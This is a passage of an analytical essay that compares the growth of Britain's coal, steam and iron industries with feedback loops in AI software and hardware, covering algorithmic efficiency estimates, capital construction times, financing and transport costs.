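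Distillation is most useful to developers who want to match an existing capability, and estimates of algorithmic progress are highest for this kind of catching up. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that, among models from 2023 to 2025, the compute needed to reach a given level of capability fell 16× a year by one averaging method and 60× by another. The institute expects about 20× for the following year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2× to 200×. These rates are little evidence of how fast the frontier moves, because a company trying to build the first model at a new level of capability has no such model to copy.

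The lowest estimates include only better algorithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post from February 2026, puts the gains since 2018, beyond a well-tuned Transformer, at probably less than 10×, or about 30 per cent a year. As a check, it compares GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, with a recent program that matches it for $73. The cost fell 600-fold in seven years. The post roughly attributes 6× of that to cheaper hardware, 8× to better data, 5× to better algorithms and 2.5× to code that makes fuller use of the chips. Excluding cheaper hardware, the cost fell 100-fold, or 1.9× a year.

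| Estimate | What it covers | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | pretraining, 2012–2023 | 1.5× | 21 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, frontier | pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.1–2.5× | 9–11 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3× | 8 months |
| Ho, 2026 | all of training | 10× | 3.6 months |
| MIRI | catching up, 2023–2025 | 16–60× | 2–3 months |

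Much of the disagreement is therefore about which gains to count. The software loop runs on a fixed stock of chips, so gains that need ever more compute should not count in full. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, most of the measured progress in pretraining depended on growing compute, and the rate without it would be closer to 1.5× a year than to 3×. Gains from better data may be an exception, since nobody yet knows how much they depend on scale.

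### Comparing AI with coal, iron and steam

Algorithmic efficiency is the natural counterpart of duty, because both measure how much result a fixed input produces, whether a bushel of coal or a given amount of computing. The average duty in Lean's reports doubled every 17 years between 1813 and 1835. Frontier pretraining efficiency grows 2.1× to 3× a year, so it doubles every 8 to 11 months, 18 to 27 times faster than duty did. The range widens to between 10 and 57 times with the small-model estimate at the low end and Ho's 10× a year at the high end.

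The comparison is imperfect because duty measured the coal an engine burned every day it ran, whereas developers use training compute before anyone uses the model. The cost of running a model is closer to duty. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) finds that the price of reaching a given test score fell by 5× to 10× a year, partly because of cheaper chips and competition between sellers. Excluding both, the paper estimates a fall of about 3× a year, which happens to equal the top of the range for pretraining.

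The computing power of chips sold each quarter can be compared with the yearly output of pig iron, since both measure how much of its main material each industry makes. The number of chips is a stricter match for tons of iron, because tonnage measures only quantity, while computing power also rises as chips improve, and a chip in 2025 did far more work than one in 2020. However, the figure for the number of chips covers only leading supercomputers. Installed steam horsepower can be compared with the total computing power of the world's AI chips, because horsepower already accounts for better engines.

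| Historical quantity | Doubling time | AI quantity | Doubling time | AI faster by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average duty, Cornwall, 1813–1835 | 17 years | Pretraining efficiency, frontier | 8–11 months | 18–27 times |
| Engine efficiency, Britain generally, about 1769–1850 | 31 years | Pretraining efficiency, frontier | 8–11 months | 33–49 times |
| Pig iron output, 1750s–1850 | 13–17 years | Computing power sold | 9 months | 17–22 times |
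| Pig iron output, 1750s–1850 | 13–17 years | Number of chips, leading supercomputers | 18 months | 9–12 times |
| Steam horsepower, 1760–1870 | 11–14 years | Computing power of all AI chips | 7–8 months | 17–24 times |

The trends for AI chips cover only a few years, and a short period can coincide with an industry's fastest growth, so it is reasonable to compare them with the best years of the older industries as well. Output of coke pig iron doubled in 7.5 years between 1788 and 1796, and the computing power of chips sold grows about ten times faster. AI chips also started from a small base, as steam did.

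The most quoted AI figure, the 5.2-month doubling time of frontier training compute, has no good equivalent among the historical series. Coal output took 26 years to double, 60 times as long, but it is a national total, while a training run is one project. The largest project can grow faster than the total by taking a larger share of it. There is still room for this, since Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI compute in 2025, but it can't go on indefinitely. If the largest run took 5 per cent of all the operations that AI chips performed in a year, and grew 5× a year while the total grew 3×, it would need every chip in the world within six years. A better historical comparison would be the largest engine or the deepest mine in Britain at each date.

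### Fast growth without a loop

None of these ratios shows that there is a feedback loop, since a quantity can also double quickly when people keep adding to its inputs. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train AI models has grown 4.4× a year since 2010, mostly because of rising spending. Even if AI now contributes to its own development, this fast growth began without its help, and for much of the period AI models could not help write research code.

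The same is true of algorithms. Suppose that efficiency doubles whenever total research effort doubles, and that a company doubles its total effort every year by hiring people. Its efficiency will then double every year even if AI does none of the research. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff numbers at frontier developers rose at least this fast between 2023 and 2025, by two- to threefold a year. They therefore use a stricter test, which is whether AI could keep speeding up its own progress if the number of researchers and the amount of training compute stopped growing. Growth rates from years when both were rising don't show whether it could.

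For the hardware loop, the answer depends on where the money comes from. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Revenue from AI customers is an output of the loop. Money from investors, or from an older business such as advertising, comes from outside it but buys the same chips and produces the same doubling time.

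## How much of the growth in coal and iron the loop itself produced

Coal, steam and iron all grew, but the loop between them may not have caused most of that growth. A larger population would also have raised coal output, because more people would have needed heating.

### The case for outside demand

Clark and Jacks (2007) argue in *Coal and the Industrial Revolution, 1700–1869* that coal output grew mainly because demand grew, and that it could have expanded at any time before 1760. They attribute the growth to larger populations, higher incomes, cheaper transport, lower taxes and improvements in iron-making. Before the railways, only the improvements in iron-making were part of the loop.

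Their argument starts from prices. Between the 1740s and the 1860s, the yearly output of the north-eastern coalfield rose twelvefold. The inflation-adjusted price of its coal nearly halved in London but rose moderately at the pithead. Two explanations fit these facts. Miners may always have been able to reach plenty more coal at about the same cost, and dug it when buyers appeared. Or the cheap seams may have run out, and better technology, including steam pumps, kept costs down. The historian Michael Flinn favoured the second explanation, which makes the loop essential to the growth in coal output.

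To choose between them, Clark and Jacks looked at the rents that mine operators paid landowners. An earlier version of the paper, *Coal and the Industrial Revolution, 1740-1869*, explains the reasoning. If coal sells for *p* a ton and costs *c* to extract, a landowner can charge up to *p* − *c* a ton. At an interest rate of *r*, the landowner gains by leaving the coal in the ground if next year's rent is likely to exceed (1 + *r*)(*p* − *c*). So if people had expected mining to become much more expensive, owners of seams that were cheap to mine would have held out for high rents. In a simulation with steeply rising costs, rents in the 1740s came to 42 per cent of the Newcastle price, about ten times as much per ton as owners actually charged. In more than 200 leases from the 1730s to the 1860s, rents averaged only about 10 per cent of the pithead price.

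The behaviour of the coal owners' cartel supports this. The Grand Allies, a group of colliery owners, paid £300 a year from 1734 to 1776 to keep St Anthony's colliery, near the Tyne, closed. An owner who expected coal to become scarce would have delayed mining even without payment.

Rents could also have been low because landowners expected better pumps to keep deep coal cheap. The leases can't show what coal would have cost without steam, because Newcomen's engine was already about thirty years old by the 1740s. They are better evidence that later improvements to the engine mattered little to the supply of coal.

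The same paper estimates that productivity in north-eastern mining rose by only about 10 per cent between the 1760s and the 1860s, or 0.1 per cent a year, compared with 3.1 per cent a year in cotton textiles. The mining figure is a lower bound because it assumes the quality of the seams did not change.

### Coal and the limit set by land

Wrigley's argument that coal mattered doesn't depend on mining having become more productive. He estimates that Britain's plants could capture at most the energy of about 40 million tons of coal a year, and much of that had to feed people and animals. By the 1850s, the mines produced 74 million tons a year. Wrigley also estimates, according to the Economics Observatory, that woodland covering half of Britain could have supplied charcoal for at most 1.25 million tonnes of iron a year, half of what the country made in 1850.

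The historian Kenneth Pomeranz argued that Britain industrialized before China partly because Britain had accessible coal near its towns, while China's lay far away in the north-west. He also argued that Europe needed great technical skill to exploit its coal, which gives the steam engine a larger role than the low rents suggest.

Clark and Jacks reply that Britain could have imported fuel. They calculate that replacing the coal burned in English homes in the 1860s would have taken 25 million acres of woodland, an area nearly equal to all of England's farmland. But the Baltic and British North America had enough wood. Importing it would have roughly doubled the cost of household fuel, a loss of at most 2 per cent of national income, and replacing industrial coal would have cost at least another 4 per cent. They call the industrial estimate no more than an interesting suggestion, and think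 iron-making would probably have moved abroad. On their figures, that would have made Britain only slightly poorer, but it would have broken the loop between British coal and British iron.

Alan Fernihough and Kevin O'Rourke's study of 2,180 European cities suggests that coal was harder to replace. According to the Economics Observatory, they found no link between coalfields and city growth before 1750, but cities near coalfields grew much faster afterwards. Some of that growth may have come at the expense of other cities, so the study doesn't measure how much coal added to total growth.

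*Accounting for Breakout in Britain* (Tepper and Borowiecki, 2013) tests the land limit more directly. It estimates the fastest rate at which population could grow without lowering living standards. In the simplest version of the model, this rate is the growth rate of technology divided by the share of income that goes to land and other fixed resources. If technology improves by 0.5 per cent a year and fixed resources earn half of all income, the rate is 1 per cent a year. If they earn a quarter, it is 2 per cent. The paper finds that the rate rose dramatically during the Industrial Revolution, mostly because of better technology and a shift away from farming, with coal playing a minor role. But it warns that these causes were probably linked. Coal may have helped to cause the shift away from farming, and the method would not count that as part of coal's contribution.

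Wrigley claims only that coal removed a barrier that would gradually have slowed growth, not that it made growth suddenly accelerate. So coal could have been essential in the long run even if the loop was weak, with each round adding little to the next.

### How much coal and iron returned to the loop

The loop's strength depended partly on how much of its output went back into it. Coal burned in homes did not help to mine more coal. Clark and Jacks put household use at 22 million tons in the 1860s. They treat this as 35 per cent of the coal, but it is closer to a quarter of national output in the annual series.

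We can estimate how much coal the engines burned from Crafts's figures for horsepower and typical fuel use. The table assumes that the average engine ran 4,000 hours a year, which is a guess, since mine pumps often ran day and night while mill engines stopped when the workers went home. It also assumes a mixture of Newcomen and Watt engines in 1800.

| Year | Steam horsepower | Coal per horsepower-hour | Coal burned by engines | Share of coal output |
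|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5,000 | 30 lb | 0.3 million tons | 5% |
| 1800 | 35,000 | 20 lb | 1.3 million tons | 8% |
| 1830 | 160,000 | 12.5 lb | 3.6 million tons | 11% |
| 1870 | 1.67 million | 5 lb | 14.9 million tons | 13% |

These figures leave out locomotives and steamships. The result for 1800 is close to the published estimate of a tenth.

Only a minority of this steam power went back into coal mining. *Stationary steam power in the United Kingdom, 1800–70* (Bottomley, 2024) cites an estimate that coal mines had 500,000 horsepower in 1870. That is 24 per cent of all stationary steam power by the older count of the total, and 15 per cent by Bottomley's higher count.

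The share of British coal used by ironworks depends on how much coal it took to make a ton of iron, which varied between works and fell over time. At one ton of coal per ton of pig iron, ironworks would have used 1.2 per cent of British coal in 1800 and 3.4 per cent in 1850. If smelting and refining together took five to eight tons of coal in 1800 and three to six in 1850, the share rose from 6–10 per cent to 10–20 per cent.

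But little of that iron went into steam engines. Britain added about 4,200 steam horsepower a year between 1800 and 1830. Even at two tons of iron per horsepower, a deliberately generous assumption, engines would have used less than 5 per cent of the iron that Britain made in 1800, and a smaller share as output grew. The economic historian G. N. von Tunzelmann, whose 1978 study of steam power Bottomley summarizes, also considered engine-makers' demand for iron minor until 1847.

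In 1913, according to government figures in Hansard (1925), pig iron production used 21.2 million tons of coal, colliery engines 18 million and railways 14.5 million. Together they used less than a fifth of that year's output of 287 million tons. Households used 33.5 million tons, and much of the rest went to factories, gasworks and buyers abroad.

If the price of iron had halved and engines had become twice as efficient, mining costs would have fallen by at most 5 per cent. In Clark and Jacks's accounts, pumping and the miners' own fuel made up 6 per cent of costs. Iron made up about 4 per cent, half of it as supplies and half as part of the mine's equipment. Miners' labour was the largest cost, at over 42 per cent.

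That would not have increased coal sales much. Clark and Jacks assume in their simulation that London bought about 1.2 per cent more coal for every 1 per cent fall in price. But only about a quarter of the London price in the 1740s was the cost of the coal at Newcastle, and the rest was shipping and tax. A 5 per cent saving at the mine would have raised London's purchases by about 1.5 per cent. Ironworks beside the pit would have bought 6 per cent more if they responded to price in the same way.

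This calculation applies to improvements in engines. It doesn't apply to the first pump at a flooded mine, because the mine can't produce any coal until the water is pumped out, no matter how small a part of the budget pumping would be.

### Steam's contribution to growth

Economists have also measured how much steam contributed to growth in the whole economy. Growth accounting, the method Crafts uses, counts the growth in machines per worker, weighted by the machines' share of national income, and the saving when machines become cheaper to use. Between 1800 and 1830 steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9 per cent a year, but income from engines was only 0.4 per cent of national income, so the growth in horsepower contributed about 0.02 percentage points a year to economic growth.

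| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

*Percentage points added to the yearly growth of output per worker, from Crafts.*

Steam therefore made its largest contribution about eighty years after Watt's patent, and two thirds of that contribution came from railways. Crafts assumes that steam power did not get cheaper between 1800 and 1830, because falling coal use in Cornwall had little effect on costs in places like Manchester. The method also leaves out any help that steam gave to invention in other industries. That help was probably small in the early period, since von Tunzelmann found that inventors had developed all the major advances in textile machinery for other kinds of power.

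Von Tunzelmann estimated that replacing every stationary steam engine in 1800 with water or wind power would have cost 0.2 per cent of national income. He used a count of 1,330 engines built in the eighteenth century, which later researchers raised to 2,500, but even twice the cost would have been only 0.4 per cent.

Bottomley disputes both the counts and the idea that water and wind could always have replaced steam. The official factory returns for 1870 recorded 1,792 steam horsepower in Suffolk, but Bottomley found nearly three times as much by searching newspapers, directories and engine-makers' registers. Applying Suffolk's pattern to the rest of the country raises the estimate of total steam capacity in 1870 by 60 per cent. Even the market town of Bury St Edmunds had to pump its water by steam, because its river didn't fall far enough to supply the roughly eight horsepower it needed.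 Comparing prices can't measure the value of an engine like this, which had no substitute.

This is a serious objection to the mid-century estimates, although a rural county may not be representative of Lancashire. The objection matters less for the years before 1830, because Suffolk still had only 16 known steam engines in 1837 and the national count for 1800 comes from a survey of individual engines, not from the factory returns. Bottomley also leaves the estimate for coal mines unchanged, so the extra engines were mostly outside the coal and iron loop.

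### Shorter lags in a weak loop

If feedback caused only part of coal's growth, shortening the lags would have sped up only that part. Coal output doubled about every 26 years between the 1750s and the 1850s. Suppose each round of the loop took five years, and some change had cut this to three months without altering the gain from each round. Output would then have doubled every 16 months if feedback had caused all the growth. If feedback had caused a tenth of it, and outside demand had kept growing as before, output would have doubled about every nine years.

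Nobody knows what fraction of the growth the loop produced, but it was probably low, at least before the railways, because only small shares of coal and iron went back into the loop. Building engines and sinking shafts faster would have sped up the growth of British coal output, but not to the pace of AI computing power. Even between 1854 and 1870, around the time steam contributed most to growth, coal output grew at a rate that would double it in 21 years.

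The first premise of the argument for escape was that the older loop grew slowly because of its physical delays. The loop's low gain also explains much of the slow growth.

### The "horsepower explosion"

Tamay Besiroglu made a related argument about AI in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, both formerly of Epoch AI, founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work. Patel is an investor in it. Besiroglu said that talk of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, is like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Physical power increased enormously, but farming, transport, law, finance and cities changed at the same time, and these changes may have mattered as much. Besiroglu and Erdil likewise expect AI to be one of many changes that speed up economic growth. Better reasoning alone would not be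 enough, because other industries would also have to innovate, improve their supply chains and find demand for new products.

The history of coal gives this argument some support. Steam added little to growth for decades, and much of the demand for coal came from outside the loop.

Patel replied that AI research is much narrower than a whole economy. The loop needs only software research, so it doesn't have to wait for changes in farming or law. Whenever AI takes less compute to run, the same chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments.

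Besiroglu accepted that logic but doubted that the loop would be strong enough. The evidence is ambiguous on whether research effort yields enough improvement for progress to accelerate, and researchers also need chips for experiments. Erdil thought rapid growth was much more plausible if AI also built factories and robots. The horsepower comparison therefore applies better to the hardware loop than to the software loop, because the hardware loop depends on mines, power stations and construction.

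There is also reason to expect a higher gain from the software loop than from the coal loop, because AI systems can replace the researchers' own labour and have begun to do so at Anthropic. Labour was the largest cost of mining, and most of it stayed manual. Steam engines drained the pits but did not replace the men who cut the coal, and the Economics Observatory notes that coal mining still employed over 7 per cent of working-age men in 1900.

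But labour is only one input to AI research. If experiments need many more chips than a developer has, extra AI researchers could add as little to progress as cheaper iron added to a coal mine's output.

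## Building physical capital

Economists call shafts, furnaces, engines and factories *fixed capital*, because their owners pay for them in advance and use them for years. The loop of coal, steam and iron needed more of it in every round. Extra coal could help miners produce more coal only after someone had raised the money for another shaft, dug it and installed an engine to drain it.

### Shafts, furnaces and engines

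Sinking a deep shaft took years. At Hetton in County Durham, where the coal lay beneath waterlogged limestone, work began on 19 December 1820 and reached the main seam, 148 yards down, on 3 September 1822. Durham Record Office's *A new era in coal mining history* reports a claim by the colliery's promoter, Arthur Mowbray, that for the first three months the pumps raised 5,000 gallons a minute from a depth of 60 yards. That would have taken about 270 horsepower, nearly a quarter of the combined power of the 57 steam engines working around Newcastle in 1769, which Smeaton had put at 1,188 horsepower.

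In *Evidence of J. Buddle before the Select Committee* (1829), the mining engineer John Buddle said the deepest working shaft he knew was 1,080 feet deep. Later shafts went deeper. Monkwearmouth took eight years to sink and was the deepest mine in the world when it opened, according to Sitelines' *Wearmouth Colliery (Pemberton Main)*. Harton, near South Shields, took just over three years, according to Co-Curate's *Harton Colliery (1841 - 1969)*.

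| Shaft | Years of sinking | Depth | Average progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hetton | 1820–1822 | 444 feet | 22 feet a month |
| Monkwearmouth | 1826–1834 | 1,578 feet | about 16 feet a month |
| Harton | 1841–1844 | 1,290 feet | 34 feet a month |

Shaft sinking was no faster in the early twentieth century. One colliery shaft, begun in 1909, took three and a half years to reach 1,188 feet, an average of 28 feet a month. The owners expected the whole colliery to cost up to £360,000 and produce 750,000 tons a year.

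Blast furnaces took less time to build. The Carron ironworks in Scotland, founded in 1759, began smelting in 1760. By 1777, a single Boulton and Watt engine at New Willey in Shropshire supplied the air for more than one furnace.

Engines were expensive at first. The Hopkin Thomas Project's *The Newcomen Engine* puts the price of an early one at about £1,200. Until 1733 the patent holders also charged royalties of up to £350 a year, which historians think slowed the engine's spread. Few firms could make the largest parts. *The Making of Steam Power Technology* (Nuvolari, 2004) reports that only four British ironworks could supply cast-iron cylinders until the early 1780s. In May 1778 Boulton and Watt were turning away orders for engines they would have to start before 1779.

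Nuvolari's counts of engines built come from a survey that Kanefsky began with a colleague, John Robey.

| Period | Newcomen-type engines | Boulton and Watt engines | Engines per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1710–1733 | 95 | – | about 40 |
| 1734–1774 | 442 | – | about 110 |
| 1775–1800 | 616 | 479 | about 420 |

The number of engines built each year doubled about every 22 years at first and later every 17. The table is incomplete, since Kanefsky and Robey traced 2,191 engines of all kinds, a third more than it includes.

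### Who paid

Britain had plenty of capital before it industrialized, but Pollard (1964) points out in *Fixed Capital in the Industrial Revolution in Britain* that most of it was in trade, finance, farming and stocks of goods. Someone had to persuade the owners to invest it in mines.

Raising the money for a mine could take longer than digging it. Surveyors found coal at Hetton in 1796, about 500 feet down. The landowner, John Lyon, commissioned a shaft in 1811 but ran out of money. The project stalled until Mowbray, his son-in-law and ten other shareholders formed the Hetton Coal Company in 1819, which Limestone Landscapes (2021) describes as the first major joint-stock company in the north-east. Miners reached the coal 26 years after it was found, but the successful sinking took less than two of those years.

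Engine makers often helped their customers to pay. In 1715 the promoters of Newcomen's engine agreed to rent one to a Tyneside colliery for £300 a year and took a two-fifths share in the colliery. Boulton and Watt's customers bought the parts and paid the firm a third of the value of the coal the engine saved. When Cornish mine owners hesitated, the firm offered in 1776 to build one engine for free, which the owners could buy if it worked. It started running at Chacewater in 1778 and immediately brought in many orders, according to a history by John Lord that The Hopkin Thomas Project reproduces.

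### Why owners kept old engines

A better engine improved the national average only when someone installed it, and the cost of fixed capital often made it sensible to wait. Suppose a Watt engine saves *S* tons of coal a year compared with a Newcomen engine of the same power, and coal costs *p* a ton. Let *W* and *N* be the yearly cost of buying each engine, spread over its life. A mine owner who needs a new engine anyway should choose Watt's if

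**pS > W − N**

An owner with a working Newcomen engine has already paid for it, so scrapping it saves none of its purchase price. Replacing it makes sense only if

**pS > W**

Nuvolari reports von Tunzelmann's estimates of the coal prices at which Watt's pumping engine became worth buying. A mine buying a new engine did better with Watt's than with Newcomen's once coal cost 5 shillings and 10 pence a ton, but replacing an old Newcomen engine was worthwhile only at 11 shillings and 3 pence. Between those prices, a mine with a Newcomen engine could sensibly keep it for decades while a neighbouring mine used a Watt engine. The ratio of the prices implies that a Newcomen engine cost about half as much to buy as Watt's.

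Collieries had the least to gain from Boulton and Watt's engines because their coal was cheap. The firm's accounts for 1782 show yearly payments of £720 from the copper mine at Dolcoath in Cornwall and £73 from a colliery near Newcastle. These payments were a third of the savings, so the engines saved about £2,160 and £220 worth of coal a year. Some of that difference may be due to the size of the engines, but the firm was reluctant to build at collieries because the savings there were so small.

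The later survey shows that builders made more Newcomen engines than Watt engines between 1775 and 1800, although Lord believed they had stopped making the older type after Watt's improvements. Northumberland had acquired 163 Newcomen engines and 20 Watt engines by the end of the century. As late as 1811, Caprington Colliery in Ayrshire bought a Newcomen engine for £352, and it pumped until electric pumps replaced it in 1901. National Museums Scotland's *The Newcomen engine and its role in Britain's industrial revolution* suggests that the owner may not have cared much about efficiency because coal was so plentiful.

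We can roughly estimate how far this held back the average. Steam horsepower grew by about 5 per cent a year between 1760 and 1800. If owners also scrapped 4 per cent of their engines each year, an engine lasted 25 years on average. This is plausible, since 57 of the roughly one hundred engines erected around Newcastle since the start of the century were still working in 1769. Newcomen engines burned about 30 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, and Watt's burned 12.5.

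If every new engine from 1775 on had been a Watt engine, older engines would still have supplied almost two thirds of the power in 1780, and the average would have been about 24 pounds. By 1800 it would have fallen to 14. But only 44 per cent of the new engines in Nuvolari's count were Watt's. At that share, assuming engines of equal size, the average in 1800 would still have been 23 pounds. Keeping old engines in use delayed progress for a few years, and continuing to buy the old design delayed it for much longer.

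Watt's engines later benefited from the same protection. By the 1840s compound engines, which use the same steam in two cylinders in turn, cost just under £15 per horsepower a year, against £24 to £25 for a Watt engine, according to *Comparative Costs of Leading British Steam Models in Relation to Water Power*. Those totals include interest and depreciation, which an owner who had already paid for a Watt engine could not recover by scrapping it. Switching therefore saved that owner less than the full difference.

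### Data centres, chip factories and power

Epoch AI estimates that a data centre drawing a gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes, takes about 2.1 years to build. That is only slightly longer than the Hetton shaft took. Individual sites range from 1 to 3.6 years, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Epoch AI counts from when satellite images or permits first show builders clearing land until the site can draw a gigawatt, even if parts of it are unfinished. This leaves out the time spent beforehand on finding land and money. The power estimates are also rough, because Epoch AI infers them partly from the cooling equipment visible from above.

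Chip factories take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) estimates what a developer has to wait for as its total investment in computing grows.

| What the developer needs | Total investment at which it matters | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
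| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre and power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to an existing fab | $30 billion | about 2 years |
| A new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

On this estimate, each tenfold increase in a developer's computing stock adds about a year to the wait. Long waits also make investors cautious, because they want to see what one expansion earns before they pay for the next. Epoch AI therefore expected growth to slow soon, and thought a trillion-dollar cluster of chips might arrive around 2035 instead of 2030. By autumn 2026, chip sales had not clearly slowed. A company in a hurry can also shorten lead times. The developer xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years was typical.

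Memory chips have already run short. The market researcher IDC estimates that supply agreements and AI orders take about half of the available memory capacity (Android Authority, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*). IDC expects smartphone prices to rise about 29 per cent in 2026 and shipments to fall about 14 per cent. AI companies can get more memory without waiting for new factories by outbidding phone makers for existing output. But because they already take half of the supply, they can double their share only once more before they have to wait for new factories.

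Electricity sets a similar limit. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* forecasts that AI data centres in the United States will need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5 per cent of American generating capacity and about 90 per cent of Britain's. Large American power plants have taken two to six years to build.

Old chips hold back the average far less than old engines did. The total computing power of AI chips tripled in 2025, so even if no chips were scrapped, about two thirds of it was less than a year old at the end of that year. Like the owner of a Newcomen engine, an owner of old chips gains by keeping them as long as they earn more than they cost to run. Where electricity is scarce, though, there may be reason to scrap an old chip sooner, because a better one could use the same electricity.

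### Doubling in nine months with two-year building times

The computing power of chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months, much less time than it takes to build a gigawatt site. This is possible because companies build many sites at once. Epoch AI's database listed at least four sites scheduled to reach a gigawatt within six months of each other. According to Epoch AI, the size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and different companies have held the record in turn.

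Computing power that doubles every nine months grows about sevenfold in 2.1 years. To sustain that pace, the sites begun today must eventually hold about seven times as much computing power as the sites opening today. Building them would take only three times the spending if performance per dollar keeps rising 1.49× a year, because chips improve while the buildings go up.

Coal shafts at Hetton and Harton took about two and three years to sink, similar to building times in computing. By the same arithmetic, with a lag of 2.1 years, coal output that doubled every 26 years grew by only about 6 per cent a round. Slow construction therefore can't explain most of the difference in growth between coal and computing. Coal owners could also have sunk many shafts at once. The main reason they didn't was probably that demand for coal, and the money to meet it, grew slowly.

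AI companies can begin so many sites only because they don't have to pay for them from the earnings of earlier sites. At the current pace, for every $10 billion of data centres already running, builders would have to begin roughly $15 billion of new ones each year. This overstates the cash they need, since they pay for chips, the largest cost, late in construction. If they paid for everything on completion, they would still need about $5 billion a year. For the hardware loop to sustain this growth by itself, the $10 billion of running data centres would have to earn that much each year after running costs, and their owners would have to spend all of it on new ones.

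Much of the money is borrowed. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026, according to *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (Reuters, 2026). The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that this makes trouble in one area more likely to spread. Financing is circular when suppliers fund their own customers, as the engine promoters of 1715 did when they took a share in a colliery that rented their engine.

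If spending on chips stayed flat, computing power would keep growing because each year's money would buy better chips. At the present rate of improvement, the computing power sold each quarter would double every 1.7 years instead of every nine months. Sites under construction would keep opening for about two years, though companies might cancel some or leave them partly empty. If spending fell by a third each year, the decline would cancel out the improvement in chips, and sales of computing power would stop growing.

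### New models on installed chips

The software loop avoids most of these delays because a better model can run immediately on chips already installed, as long as it fits on them. A mine owner replaced a working engine only if the coal saved would pay for a whole new one. Switching models requires no new machine, so *W* in the rule above is close to zero and even a small improvement is worth installing everywhere.

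Developers can also move chips quickly from one job to another. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, has recently doubled about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. No company could build data centres that fast, so most of the increase probably came from chips OpenAI already had. The growth must slow once research takes up a large share of those chips.

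A fixed stock of chips still limits how many copies of an AI model can run at once. If a better model needs twice as much computing per task, the same chips can do only half as many tasks.

### Robots that build factories

A hardware loop without human labour would need robots that could build more robots, as well as the factories and machines to make them. Davidson and Hadshar give two reasons why this loop would grow more slowly than one based on software. Robot efficiency doubles perhaps every one to four years, compared with a year or less for AI algorithms. A complex factory also takes longer to build than a new AI system takes to train.

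They estimate how fast the number of robots could double with today's physical technology if AI could control them as well as people control their own bodies. Their preferred method starts from the fact that American manufacturers produced $2.60 of value in 2022 for every $5.40 of buildings and equipment. If all of that value went into more buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. They think better management by AI would shorten this to a year or less.

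The other method estimates how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, at twice the average worker's productivity, would produce six times as much, or $240,000 a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. Davidson and Hadshar lengthen this to one to two years, because rapid growth would require new factories, and building them in weeks would be very expensive. They then shorten it to about a year, because AI would replace the human planning and design work included in the robot's price.

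They describe the work as a rough research note, and its appendix gives "a few years", which is less precise than the one-year figure in the main text. The world's stock of robots last doubled over six years. The first method also assumes that everything the factories make goes back into the loop. If only a fifth did, the two-year doubling time would become about ten years. Coal had this problem of limited reinvestment. The incentive to reinvest might be much stronger with robots, and companies could speed up the early rounds by converting existing factories, such as car plants.

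Even a one-year doubling time would be far shorter than coal's, so the time needed to build physical capital would slow the hardware loop, but not to the pace of the Industrial Revolution. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* argues that the case for self-improvement is stronger in physical industry than in software. Factories that can build factories already exist in a sense, with people doing part of the work, but it is uncertain whether better software alone can keep producing better software.

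The hardware loop is therefore subject to the same limit, while the software loop mostly avoids it, at least in the time needed to put an improvement to use. If funding for data centres stopped growing, the software loop could continue, but without much of the extra computing power that has helped it so far.

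## Transport of coal, chips, power and software

Coal could support further growth in coal, steam and iron only where someone could burn it. Pumping engines stood beside the mines, but most ironworks, mills and households also had to pay for transport, which often cost more than the coal.

### Why coal needed water

Coal is heavy and was cheap at the mine, so its price rose quickly with distance. *The development of the railway network in Britain 1825-1911* (Shaw-Taylor and You) estimates that carrying coal ten miles by road typically doubled its pithead price in the eighteenth century. People rarely burned coal more than 10 to 15 miles from a coalfield or navigable water.

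Boats were cheaper than wagons because they met much less friction than wheels on a rough road. According to Satchell's *Navigable waterways and the economy of England and Wales*, one horse could pull about 0.6 tons in a wagon on a soft road, 30 tons in a river barge and 50 tons in a barge on a broad canal. In 1782 it was cheaper to send chalk marl, a soil improver, about 48 miles around Norfolk by river than to cart it seven or eight miles.

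*The Transportation Revolution and the English Coal Industry, 1695–1842* (Allen 2023) estimates the cost of moving coal. The table converts these rates to pence per ton-mile. The last column shows how far coal could travel before transport costs doubled a pithead price of 5 shillings (60 pence), roughly the price near Newcastle at all three dates.

| Carriage | 1695 | 1795 | 1842 | Miles to double the price, 1842 |
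|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 4.3d | 7.1d | 3.8d | 16 |
| Canal | – | – | 2.8d | 22 |
| River | 0.8d | 2.0d | 0.9d | 68 |
| Sea | 0.6d | 0.5d | 0.3d | 183 |

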